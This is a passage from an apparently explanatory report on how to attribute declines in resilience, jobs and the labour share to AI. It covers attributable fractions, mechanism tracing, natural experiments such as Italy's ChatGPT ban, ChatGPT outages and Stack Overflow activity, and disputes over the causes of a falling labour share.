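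FAR = 1 − P₀/P₁

P₁ is the probability of the event in the world as it is, and P₀ is its probability in a world without human-caused warming. If a flood of a given size had a 1% chance each year without warming and has a 1.5% chance with it, the fraction is 1 − 1/1.5, or one third, so a third of the present risk is due to warming, although this doesn't mean that warming caused a third of any one flood.

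The formula would apply equally well to AI and, say, a week-long failure of a country's payment system. *Causal attribution fractions, and the attribution of smoking and BMI* uses a formula of the same form for disease. P₀ is hard to find. Climate scientists calculate it by running physical models of the atmosphere and oceans many times without the greenhouse gases that people have added. They can test these models against long temperature records and events such as volcanic eruptions, which cool the planet for a year or two.

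Nobody has a tested model of a society without AI. Suppose the yearly risk of the payment failure is known to be 1.5% now, but the risk without AI can only be estimated at between 0.5% and 2%. The fraction of the risk attributable to AI could then be anywhere from −33% to 67%, where a negative figure means that AI has reduced the risk.

Counting past failures would not narrow this range much. To distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 1.5%, so that the difference is twice its standard error, researchers would need about 4,000 years of records with AI and another 4,000 without. Two hundred countries could supply 4,000 years of records in two decades, but these would be enough only if the countries' failures were independent, and countries that share suppliers tend to fail together.

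The formula also does not test whether a link is causal. *Update of the fractions of cardiovascular diseases and mental disorders* notes that calculating an attributable fraction implies a causal association. Putting a correlation into the formula will still produce a precise-looking percentage.

### Tracing the mechanism

Researchers can also follow a suspected cause step by step and look for evidence at each step. In the earlier example, a bank replaced branches with a chatbot, which left customers without cash when a storm knocked out the mobile network.

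| Step | Evidence to look for | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot replaced visits to branches | Visits fell soon after its launch | Customers had already moved to the bank's app |
| The bank closed branches as a result | Board papers from before the closures give this reason | The bank was cutting costs anyway |
| Customers lost their only source of cash in an outage | No other cash point nearby worked without the network | A post office nearby still paid out cash |
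| The storm did more harm | People near closed branches went without essentials for longer than people near open ones | The storm was worse in those areas |

Evidence is most useful when the rival explanation would not predict it. A fall in branch visits is weak evidence for the chatbot, because the app would also have caused one. Board papers that give the chatbot as the reason for the closures are much stronger evidence. If the bank had decided on the closures a year before it considered a chatbot, the second step would be wrong and the whole account would fail, however convincing the other steps were.

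A series of plausible steps can be improbable as a whole. If an account has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole account has only a 41% chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) breaks down a much larger claim, that gradual delegation to AI could permanently disempower people, into three conditions. Institutions must hand over consequential decisions, this must weaken people's ability to challenge and revise them, and people must lose every realistic means of restoring that ability. Examples of institutions handing over decisions are easy to find, but they are only weak evidence that people would be unable to regain control.

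Interviews can help with steps that take place inside an organisation. Anthropic's economists interviewed staff at 58 American companies, and two thirds said their company was hiring fewer people than it would without AI, according to Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026). The staff were describing the counterfactual directly, but all the companies were Anthropic's customers, and a manager may find it more flattering to credit AI than to admit that sales are weak.

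Tracing can detect effects that reach everyone, which comparisons between groups miss. It is less useful for measuring how widespread an effect is, because we can't infer from a well-documented account of one bank how many other banks did the same.

### Are the mechanisms specified well enough to trace?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual accounts of AI risk, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, leave out the social mechanisms that would decide the outcome. He reads them as describing feedback loops that only make matters worse and a public that hardly resists. He thinks this is historically implausible. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI in 2023. He also expects countries to diverge because, for example, workers have stronger protections in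 the European Union than in the United States.

This objection matters for measurement because AI's effect includes the reactions it provokes. Suppose cloned voices lower trust among a bank's customers by 8 points, and the bank responds by calling customers back before large transfers, which restores 5. The net loss is 3 points, and the new procedure also stops frauds that have nothing to do with AI. A researcher who traced only the harmful steps would report a loss of 8 points. Sahoo's model of government has a similar fault because it allows human capacity to fall but never recover.

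The best reply is that resistance does not necessarily restore resilience. Strikes, sabotage and political conflict over AI could themselves weaken institutions, and Kasirzadeh's scenario includes riots. Her zigzag path also allows for partial recoveries. Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in the disempowerment these accounts describe. He warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves as they have before, because those of us looking back are survivors. He adds that he has not turned his list of mechanisms into a systematic procedure for building scenarios.

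The reply shows that the accumulative hypothesis could be true despite resistance, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to test. If calm acceptance of AI and violent opposition to it can both count as signs of weakening, almost any observation fits the hypothesis. Proponents would need to specify in advance which reactions they expect to restore resilience, which they expect to reduce it, and how large the restorative reactions would have to be to offset the harm.

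### A checklist for claims that AI caused a decline

These questions apply equally to a claim that AI did no damage.

1. What exactly declined, resilience or only performance on ordinary days?
2. When did the decline begin? If it began before people were using the AI in question, that AI can explain at most a later acceleration.
3. How did the researchers measure the dose, and do they get the same answer with another measure? Check for changes in the wording of a survey and in who uses a platform.
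4. What do they think would have happened without AI, and how do they know? A simple comparison with 2019 would include the effects of the pandemic.
5. Could AI have affected the comparison group? If so, a result of zero does not mean that AI had no effect.
6. What other causes did the decline need? If the claim gives AI a percentage, find out which rule produced it and whether other causes could have equally large percentages.
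7. Is there evidence for each step between AI and the harm, and would it look different if a rival explanation were true?
8. Does the estimate include AI's benefits and people's responses to its harms?
9. What result would have led the researchers to the opposite conclusion, and did they specify it before they saw the data?

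## Natural experiments from the spread of generative AI

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023, while programmers in Austria could still use it. Neither group chose whether ChatGPT was available, so any difference in how their work changed is unlikely to reflect how keen they were on AI. This is a natural experiment, in which something outside the researchers' control exposes one group and not another. The uneven spread of generative AI has created several kinds of natural experiment. Researchers have also used weaker comparisons, in which people or firms chose whether to adopt it.

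| Source of variation | Comparison | Main threat | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | People in the country with the ban and similar people elsewhere | Something else happened there that week | Repeat the analysis for a week without a ban |
| Outage | Minutes when the AI was down and matching minutes when it was up | Big news overloads the AI and also changes behaviour | Leave out days with big news |
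| Uneven access | Groups that can easily use the AI and groups that can't | The second group finds a way in | Track access; drop each comparison group in turn |
| Staggered adoption | Early adopters and others | Adopters were already on a different path | Compare their trends before adoption |
| Differing exposure | Jobs AI can do much of and jobs it can't | Exposed jobs have something else in common | Look at exposed jobs that lack it |

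### The four-cell comparison

Most of these studies use difference-in-differences. In such a study, researchers might record the share of programmers who publish code on a given day, just before and just after a ban starts.

| | Before | During the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 25% | 22% | −3 points |
| Neighbouring countries | 24% | 20% | −4 points |

Activity in Italy fell by 3 points after the ban, but Easter was approaching, and activity in neighbouring countries without a ban fell by 4 points. The ban's estimated effect is Italy's change minus the neighbours' change, −3 − (−4) = +1, a slight increase. Without this comparison, the 3-point fall in Italy would look like an effect of the ban.

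This would be wrong if Italians always slow down less than their neighbours before Easter. Researchers can check with a placebo test, repeating the subtraction for the week before Easter in an earlier year. If they get +1 again, the ban probably had no effect.

The attributable loss defined earlier, D(1) − D(0), has the same form, but it compares the drop caused by a shock with and without AI. Most studies of AI's spread don't include a shock. They compare ordinary days before and after AI arrived, which at best gives Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the half of the calculation that covers conditions without a shock.

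Bans and outages come closer, because losing the AI is a small shock. People who had never adopted AI would lose nothing in an outage, so D(0) is about zero and the whole drop is attributable loss. But this is the loss for only that shock, and the same people might cope well or badly with a flood.

### Programmers during Italy's ban

Kreitmeir and Raschky studied the Italian ban twice and got very different results. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), they followed just over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. They mainly counted releases, finished versions of software that other people can install. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about 50% over the first two working days of the ban. Over the next three working days, it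 was no longer significantly below normal. By Bruneau's measure, the loss was about 100 percentage-point days, or one full day of releases.

Many Italians looked for ways around the ban. Google searches for virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, jumped on the first working day. Use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymising network, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggested that programmers lost time setting up these workarounds and then carried on with ChatGPT. If so, the quick recovery is not very reassuring, because it depended on regaining access to ChatGPT, which would be impossible if ChatGPT itself had failed.

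The 50% figure is also fragile. The main analysis tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and only one of the eight results was significant at the 5% level. With eight independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the earlier paper. It adds Spain to the comparison group, increases the sample to more than 36,000 users, and compares the four working days from 27 March with the four from 3 April. It does not report the 50% fall. It classes users as "less experienced" if they opened their GitHub account in 2017 or later.

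| Users | Outcome on a given day | Average | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Produced any output | 23.1% | +0.6 points, not significant |
| Less experienced | Produced any output | 23.4% | +1.9 points, borderline |
| Experienced | Produced any output | 22.9% | −0.8 points, not significant |
| All | Closed an issue | 1.4% | −0.45 points, significant |

Less experienced users did slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code and they were slow to spot the errors, or it may just have distracted them. Placebo tests on the previous week and on the week before Easter 2022 did not produce the same pattern, and dropping any one comparison country changed the results little.

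The last row is the most relevant to resilience. An issue is usually a reported fault or a request, so closing one is often repair work, and the chance of closing one on a given day fell by almost a third. This is a sign of dependence on AI for the kind of work a society needs after something breaks, but a small one, because other AI coding tools remained available and ChatGPT was only four months old.

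Investors seem to have expected more damage. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian firms highly exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. This difference measures investors' expectations for the firms, which may have operated normally throughout.

### Traders when ChatGPT goes down

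An outage is harder to evade than a ban and usually comes without notice. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) used ChatGPT outages to find out whether professional investors rely on it. *Generative AI and the stock market*, an account by Chong published by their university, reports that they found eight major outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. These lasted from 18 minutes to four hours and averaged about two hours.

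Trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, though another page from the university, SMU, gives a figure of about 6%. At 10%, a two-hour outage would reduce trading by about 12 minutes' worth of normal volume. The fall began only about half an hour into an outage, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders.

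The main risk in this design is that heavy use might cause ChatGPT to fail, perhaps after big financial news that also affects trading. The outages came on different days and at different times, and the researchers checked news reports to make sure no other service had failed at the same moments. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* found that retail investors' trading fell by 5.6% during outages. The result held after excluding days with inflation figures or central bank meetings, and a placebo test found no effect.

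A fall in trading is not necessarily harmful. Prices also moved less during the outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed investors were trading, but which could equally be described as a calmer market. To measure resilience, researchers would need to know whether prices took longer to reflect bad news, and whether investors caught up once ChatGPT was back.

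The fall was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, so investors missed the AI most when they had urgent news to interpret. If this holds generally, losses measured during an outage on a quiet day will understate the losses from an outage in a crisis.

Researchers could track dependence over time by applying this method to every outage, as long as they adjusted for the number of users. If trading falls by 6% when 10% of investors use the AI, and by 15% in a later outage when 25% do, the typical user is about as dependent as before. A fall of 20% in the later outage would mean that the typical user had become more dependent.

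### Programmers who stopped asking each other

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with four sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in Russia and China. The other two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at.

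The data run from January 2022 to May 2023. Relative to the other sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and by about 25% towards the end of that period. Weekly posts fell from around 60,000 to 40,000. They were already falling by about 7,000 a year, but over six months that trend would account for only about 3,500 of the 20,000 drop.

Before the release, activity on the five sites had moved similarly. The result also held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend, and when they left out the Russian and Chinese sites. The last check matters because Russia invaded Ukraine during the comparison period.

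ChatGPT took over good questions as well as bad ones. The votes that posts received barely changed, and people who had posted between 1 and 100 times before cut their posting by a little over a fifth, while newcomers' posts fell by only 8%. However, Burtch and colleagues, using a different method, found a sharp fall among newcomers, whom a site needs to replace the experts who leave.

Better models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so the four sites could no longer be used to estimate what would have happened without AI. Even in the first six months, some Russian and Chinese programmers used ChatGPT through workarounds, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound.

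This is strong evidence that AI changed ordinary activity in an information system, but not that it reduced resilience. A programmer who gets a good answer from ChatGPT loses nothing that day. Resilience may be lost because the public archive, which people could still use if their AI failed, will have less about software released since 2022. To test whether this gap matters, researchers could have programmers fix faults in older and newer software without AI, and measure how much longer the faults in newer software take to fix.

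### Danish workers and the employers who encouraged chatbots

The best data on staggered adoption come from Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of everyone's pay. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses surveys of workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect early, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. The late 2024 round had 25,000 respondents in 7,000 workplaces. The paper compares workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release, and does the same for workplaces.

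They found no effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, two years after the release. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day and reported large gains.

Work had nevertheless changed. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one and 28% used one daily. Of all chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. Some had new tasks, such as reviewing the AI's output.

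People who adopt chatbots early may be more ambitious than their colleagues, and their pay might have grown faster anyway, which could hide a harmful effect. Comparing the two groups' pay in the years before ChatGPT is a partial check, since ambitious people's pay should already have been growing faster then. Comparing adopters with their colleagues would also miss effects that reach everyone.

The null result is only limited evidence about resilience. Steady pay is good news for households' economic buffers, at least up to 2024, but payroll records don't show whether an accountant on the same salary and hours could still close the books without a chatbot. The next time a cyberattack or long outage hits Danish workplaces, researchers could use the same infrastructure to compare how far hours and revenue fall at those that had encouraged chatbots and those that had not. They could also use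 Denmark's wealth register to see whether adopters' savings had changed.

### The dispute over young workers

The most disputed comparison is between occupations with different levels of exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, analysed payroll records of millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no sign of economy-wide job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

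Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, attribute the fall in juniors' share of new hires to remote work, which makes it harder to train and supervise beginners. They used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia, according to Fortune (2026). Considered separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predict a fall of around 5 percentage points in that share by 2025. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply, often until it is indistinguishable from zero.

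The timing gives some support to explanations other than AI. The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. In September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI, according to Employ America. Researchers at the New York Fed found that remote work could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic (Allwork.Space, 2026).

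Jobs exposed to AI also tend to be exposed to remote work, so the two explanations can be distinguished only in jobs that have one exposure without the other.

| | Job can be done remotely | Job must be done on site |
|---|---|---|
| High AI exposure | Both predict fewer juniors | Only AI predicts fewer juniors |
| Low AI exposure | Only remote work predicts fewer juniors | Neither does |

The evidence from the top right cell favours AI as the explanation. In the 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, when the gap was 16%, the result held after excluding jobs that people could do remotely. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Schindler's result, but the two teams used different records, and one counted employees while the other looked at hiring. The obvious next step would be to run both analyses on the same data.

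Remote work may also have made it easier for firms to adopt AI. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, a 2026 paper, cites a finding that firms which moved further towards remote work in the pandemic later mentioned AI more often in their job advertisements. One suggested reason is that both require firms to write down what staff used to pick up in person. If so, part of any AI effect would not have happened without remote work, and it is hard to give each a separate share of the effect because they are joint causes.

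*The Capability Transfer* (2026) puts the gap at 15% in the data to July 2025 and 19% a year later. We would expect this growth if the cause were AI, which has kept improving, but a single lasting cut in hiring would also widen the gap. Suppose employers hire 20% fewer 22-year-olds each year from some point on. The 22-to-25 group contains four years of recruits, so its employment is down by 5% after one year, 10% after two, 15% after three and 20% after four, and then stays there. If hiring fell once, in 2022, the gap should stop growing at about the end of 2026. If it keeps widening for several years after that, a growing cause such as AI becomes much more likely.

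Firms that have called staff back to the office provide another test. If remote work caused the decline in junior hiring, hiring at these firms should recover even if they use as much AI as before, but it should not recover if AI was the cause.

It would also help to know whether the firms that cut junior hiring are the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed Danish occupations, but it was no larger in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. This counts against the simplest AI explanation, that firms stopped hiring because they had adopted AI, but they may still have stopped because they expected AI to do the work later.

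Conversable Economist (2026) adds a third possibility, that recent graduates learned less because the pandemic disrupted their education. That problem should persist in the same people as they age and disappear among later graduates. It should affect nurses as well as programmers, unless employers in occupations exposed to AI care more about the missing skills.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed jobs. This suggests that AI is not the main cause of the weak job market for young people, but it doesn't rule out an extra loss in exposed occupations. 6abc's *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates* reports that the Stanford team accepted in a February follow-up that other changes at the time of ChatGPT's release could have driven a divergence that began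 then.

It is plausible but unproven that AI has affected young workers in some occupations, and the size of any effect is very uncertain. Even a proven effect would mean only that fewer people are training to become experts, which thins a buffer but is not yet a measured loss of resilience. If remote work turns out to be the cause, the future shortage of experts could be just as serious, but it would not be attributable to AI.

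### Adding a shock to the comparison

Researchers could use the same methods to study courts, schools, local newspapers and public services, provided the comparison includes a shock. Suppose some courts adopt AI scheduling between two storms and others do not. Each figure below is the percentage of their normal hearings that the courts lost in the week of a storm.

| | First storm, no AI anywhere | Second storm | Change |
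|---|---|---|---|
| Courts that adopted AI in between | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| Courts that did not | 22% | 25% | +3 points |

In the second storm, the courts with AI lost 15 points more than the others. But 8 points of that gap existed before any court had AI, perhaps because short-staffed courts were the most eager to adopt it. The difference-in-differences estimate is 10 − 3 = 7 points. This one estimates attributable loss, because every figure in the table is a drop caused by a shock.

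The estimate assumes that the second storm was worse than the first by the same amount for both groups. Researchers could check this by comparing rainfall and road closures near each court. They would also need records from before the courts adopted AI, so court services that plan to introduce it should start now to record how they cope with disruptions.

### Why small effects may not scale

A two-hour outage in 2023 is a poor guide to a two-week outage today, partly because people now use AI more. The share of code written with AI assistance in the United States rose from around 5% in 2022 to nearly 30% at the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Programmers who lost ChatGPT in April 2023 had been writing code without it the previous autumn, so they had recent practice that someone who has never worked without AI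 would lack.

Local failures are also easier to survive, because users of one failed AI service can switch to another, much as the attacked hospital could send its patients to its neighbour. In a wider failure, the services still running may not have enough computing power to serve everyone who switches.

AI's benefits can reverse as more people adopt it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI first makes markets more efficient by helping investors use information. As adoption spreads, more investors make the same mistakes at the same time, and efficiency falls. A study done early in adoption would find only the improvement.

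Nor do small gains from adopting AI imply that losing it would do little damage. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI's large gains in writing code only partly carried through to finished software, because people still had to do other steps. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that neither can easily replace the other. In a standard production formula that gives AI effort A and human effort H equal weight, this elasticity implies

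output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If both start at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%, but halving it cuts output by 39%. The equal weights are illustrative, and the formula allows no time for people to find another way of working. The example still shows how a team could gain modestly from more AI and lose heavily from an interruption.

Scaling up the results of a short study can also overstate the damage. The fall in Italian releases lasted two days, so assuming it continued throughout the ban would greatly overestimate the loss. In a long outage, some people would relearn old methods and employers would bring back retired staff. How much of this would happen depends on whether the retired staff, the manuals and the time to practise are still available, which a two-hour outage does not test.

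## The falling labour share as a test of attribution

Generative AI has been in wide use for only about four years, but research on the labour share suggests that more data may not settle the disputes over AI's effects. The labour share is the fraction of national or sectoral income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, and the United States has quarterly figures for it back to 1947. *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share* (Grossman and Oberfield, 2022) found more than 12,000 books and papers from a single decade that contain the phrase "labor share" and the word "decline". It concluded that economists still lack a firm understanding of why the share fell.

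American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share on record, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that the average was 62.4% in the 1980s and 61.7% in the 1990s. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman estimated that the share fell by about 5 percentage points worldwide after 1975. Other economists dispute that estimate, partly because countries differ in how they treat the value of owner-occupied housing.

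### Five labour shares for one economy

The labour share is workers' pay divided by total income, but economists disagree about what to include in each. In a hypothetical country, total income is 100 in each of two years.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | 56 | 53 |
| Income of the self-employed | 12 | 9 |
| Rent that homeowners save by owning | 6 | 8 |
| Depreciation (the cost of replacing worn-out capital) | 12 | 16 |
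| Other income of owners | 14 | 14 |

The totals include investment in software and other intellectual property, worth 2 in the earlier year and 6 in the later one. Each of the last three rows below changes one thing in the second row.

| Definition of the labour share | Earlier | Later | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay only | 56.0% | 53.0% | 3.0 |
| Employees' pay plus two thirds of self-employed income | 64.0% | 59.0% | 5.0 |
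| Leave homeowners' rent out of total income | 68.1% | 64.1% | 4.0 |
| Leave depreciation out of total income | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
| Treat intellectual property as a running cost | 65.3% | 62.8% | 2.5 |

The two-thirds figure is arbitrary, because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for her work and how much is a return on her shop. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees. Michael Elsby, Bart Hobijn and Ayşegül Şahin attributed about a third of the apparent decline in the American labour share to this method, combined with a fall in the self-employed share of total hours worked.

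Looking only at corporations avoids that problem but introduces another, since business owners can often choose whether to call their income pay or profit. Smith and colleagues estimated that 1.6 points of the fall in the corporate labour share came from owners relabelling their income in response to tax changes, which requires no other change in the firms.

American statisticians used to treat software as a running cost, like electricity, but now count it as an investment, which adds it to total income. Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng recalculated the labour share under the old rules. By their figures, the share was low in recent years but well within the range of the past century. Counting depreciation as income also lowers the labour share. Benjamin Bridgman and Matthew Rognlie each found that labour's share of income net of depreciation was within its historical range,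 while its gross share was at a record low.

The official American series leaves out owner-occupied housing but includes depreciation and intellectual property. Including depreciation matters for AI because chips and software wear out or become obsolete quickly. A boom in data centres could lower the gross share just because companies must set aside more income to replace equipment. The net share is the better measure for a study of economic buffers, since nobody can save or spend the income that goes on replacing old servers.

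Despite these disagreements, Grossman and Oberfield find a fair amount of consensus that the American labour share is well below its level in the 1970s and 1980s, however it is measured.

### The suspects

Economists have proposed at least seven causes. The estimates below are as Grossman and Oberfield report them.

| Suspected cause | How it would lower the share | Estimated size | A reason for doubt |
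|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper capital goods | Firms replace workers with machines | About half of the global fall (Karabarbounis and Neiman) | Needs machines to replace workers more easily than many studies find |
| Automation | Machines take over workers' tasks | About 7 points in 19 countries, 1970–2007 (Autor and Salomons) | Wages across the economy may have adjusted |
| Dominant firms | Sales move to large firms that spend less of their revenue on pay | Larger falls where a few firms gained sales (Autor and colleagues); no agreed total | In American manufacturing, the share also fell inside the growing firms |
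| Market power | Higher prices relative to costs leave more for profit | Profits up by 13.5 points of output, 1984–2014 (Barkai) | Some of this "profit" may be an unmeasured return on capital |
| Trade and foreign investment | Production moves to places or firms that use less labour | 1.2 points in the average country, from multinational firms (Sun) | Autor and colleagues found no link with Chinese imports in American manufacturing |
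| Weaker unions | Workers bargain for less | No agreed total; membership fell from about a third of American private-sector workers to 6% | Technology may have weakened the unions |
| Ageing workers | Older people change jobs less, so employers can pay them less than they produce | 59% of the American fall since 1980 (Glover and Short) | Rests on a comparison between industries |

Barkai's figure exceeds the entire fall in the labour share because he estimates that the share going to capital also fell. He separates the normal return on buildings and machines from pure profit, which is what remains after a firm has paid for both labour and capital.

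Of these mechanisms, automation is the closest to what people fear from AI. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that robots differ from older machines because a robot does the drilling itself, while a better drill makes a worker more productive. They found that wages and employment fell in American areas more exposed to robots, relative to other areas, but they had no local data on the labour share. German researchers had such data and found that the share fell in more exposed areas relative to less exposed ones.

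### Whether cheaper machines lower the share

The first explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how readily firms replace one with the other. If the elasticity is 1.25, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to wages leads firms to use about 1.25% more capital per worker.

Suppose workers receive 65% of income and capital becomes 25% cheaper relative to wages.

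| Elasticity | Increase in capital per worker | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 21% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 33% | 65.0% |
| 1.25 | 43% | 63.3% |

If the elasticity is 1, firms buy just enough extra machinery to offset its lower price, so the labour share stays the same. If it is above 1, they buy so much more that the labour share falls. If it is below 1, they spend less on capital relative to wages, and the labour share rises.

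Karabarbounis and Neiman estimated an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25 by comparing countries where capital goods became cheaper at different rates. Many other studies put the elasticity below 1, in which case cheaper capital goods would raise the labour share, not lower it as they argue. Their explanation also doesn't fit the period between the 1950s and the 1970s, when capital goods became cheaper but the labour share was stable.

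If the elasticity is low, AI could still lower the labour share, but not simply because it is a cheap form of capital. Someone who expects a fall needs to argue that AI takes over tasks, as robots do, faster than new tasks for people appear. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new tasks and about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones. The projected share therefore depends heavily on the assumption about how many new tasks will appear.

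### From one industry to the whole economy

Most evidence on automation comes from comparing industries, firms or regions. These comparisons can show a large effect even when the national labour share has not changed.

Suppose two equally large industries each pay 65% of their income to workers. A new tool lets each worker in the first industry do 20% more work, but the second industry has no use for it. Wages then rise by 10% in both, because they compete for the same workers. If the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is 0.65, the labour share in the first industry falls to 64.3%, since its workers do 20% more for only 10% more pay. In the second industry it rises to 65.8%, since firms there pay more for the same work and can't easily replace people with machines. A researcher who compared the two industries would conclude that the tool lowered the labour share by 1.5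 points, even though the average across both is still 65%.

Grossman and Oberfield apply this reasoning to the 7-point estimate in the table. David Autor and Anna Salomons obtained that estimate by relating changes in each industry's labour share to its productivity growth. One version of their analysis gave a coefficient of −0.58. Grossman and Oberfield calculate that the coefficient would have been about −0.54 if technology had only made labour more productive, which would have left the national share unchanged in the long run. The data are therefore consistent with technology having had either a large effect on the national labour share or almost none.

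A study of AI that compared banks with builders would have the same weakness unless researchers also estimated how AI had changed wages throughout the economy.

### Why the explanations add up to too much

Karabarbounis and Neiman claim to explain half of the global fall in the labour share. For the United States, Glover and Short claim to explain 59% of the fall, and Barkai claims that rising concentration explains most of it. These three shares total more than 150%, although the first is for the world rather than the United States. Grossman and Oberfield put the total for the whole literature at three or four times the actual decline.

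One reason is that the causes overlap. Better computers can replace clerks, but they may also help large firms more than small ones, which increases concentration and lets those firms charge higher prices. Cheap communications make it easier to move work abroad, which weakens unions. Studies of automation, market power and unions may therefore each measure part of the same effect. Grossman and Oberfield suggest that technology and market power may both be responsible. This is shared causation, as in the bank run example.

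They also suspect that economists, wanting to explain a fall, had little reason to study forces that raised the share. Suppose some forces lowered the share by a total of 12 percentage points and others raised it by 4. The share would fall by 8 points, and accurate studies of the first group would together explain 150% of the decline. A total above 100% therefore doesn't prove that any one study is wrong.

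AI research is vulnerable to both problems. A company that adopts AI may outgrow its rivals, raise its prices and hire fewer juniors, and three papers could each count the same resulting fall in its labour share. Few people are looking for ways AI might raise the national labour share, for instance by helping small firms compete with large ones.

### How much of the recent fall could be due to AI

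Generative AI cannot have caused most of the decline. The American labour share had already fallen to about 56% in 2013, according to Grossman and Oberfield, so roughly two thirds of the drop from the 1990s average to today's 53.0% had happened nine years before ChatGPT. By 2022 the share was at its lowest since the Great Depression, according to an abstract by Karabarbounis reproduced in Jayakumar's *Capital versus Labor Share of Income* (2026).

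The fall since the pandemic could more plausibly be due to AI, but it has ordinary explanations too. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, compared it with earlier business cycles and found that the labour share's movements over the cycle, and the part due to activity shifting between businesses, were similar to those in the past. AI could still have had an effect, but this pattern can be explained without one.

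Inflation also affects the labour share, which falls whenever productivity and prices together grow faster than hourly pay. In the second quarter of 2026, by the first official estimates, hourly pay rose at an annual rate of 2.7%, productivity at 1.4% and the prices businesses received at 7.0%. These figures imply a fall in the share of about 0.7 points in three months. If prices had risen at an annual rate of 1.3%, the share would not have changed. People who expect AI to lower the share mostly expect it to do so by raising productivity, which grew more slowly than pay that quarter.

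Some of the recent movements are also too small to trust. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported a record low of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) later reported that the share had hit a record low of 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Both can be right only if statisticians revised the earlier figure up by at least 0.3 percentage points between the two reports.

The economist Joel Prakken goes further, arguing that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, the labour share, correctly measured, had not fallen at all. He corrects for customs duties, which have surged. Suppose workers receive 55 and owners 45, and new duties then add 2 to the value of output. The government receives the 2, so the labour share falls from 55% to 53.9%, even though workers and owners still receive 55 and 45. Prakken allows that AI's effects could be hidden in particular sectors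 or appear later.

Studies that look directly for AI's effect on the labour share have found small effects or have measured something else. Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, used patents to track where firms were developing AI from 2000 onwards. They compared changes in regions' labour shares, controlling for investment, other technology, the age of the population and the concentration of firms. Each doubling of a region's AI patents was associated with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in its labour share. They estimate that AI development lowered the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points, from an average of 52%.

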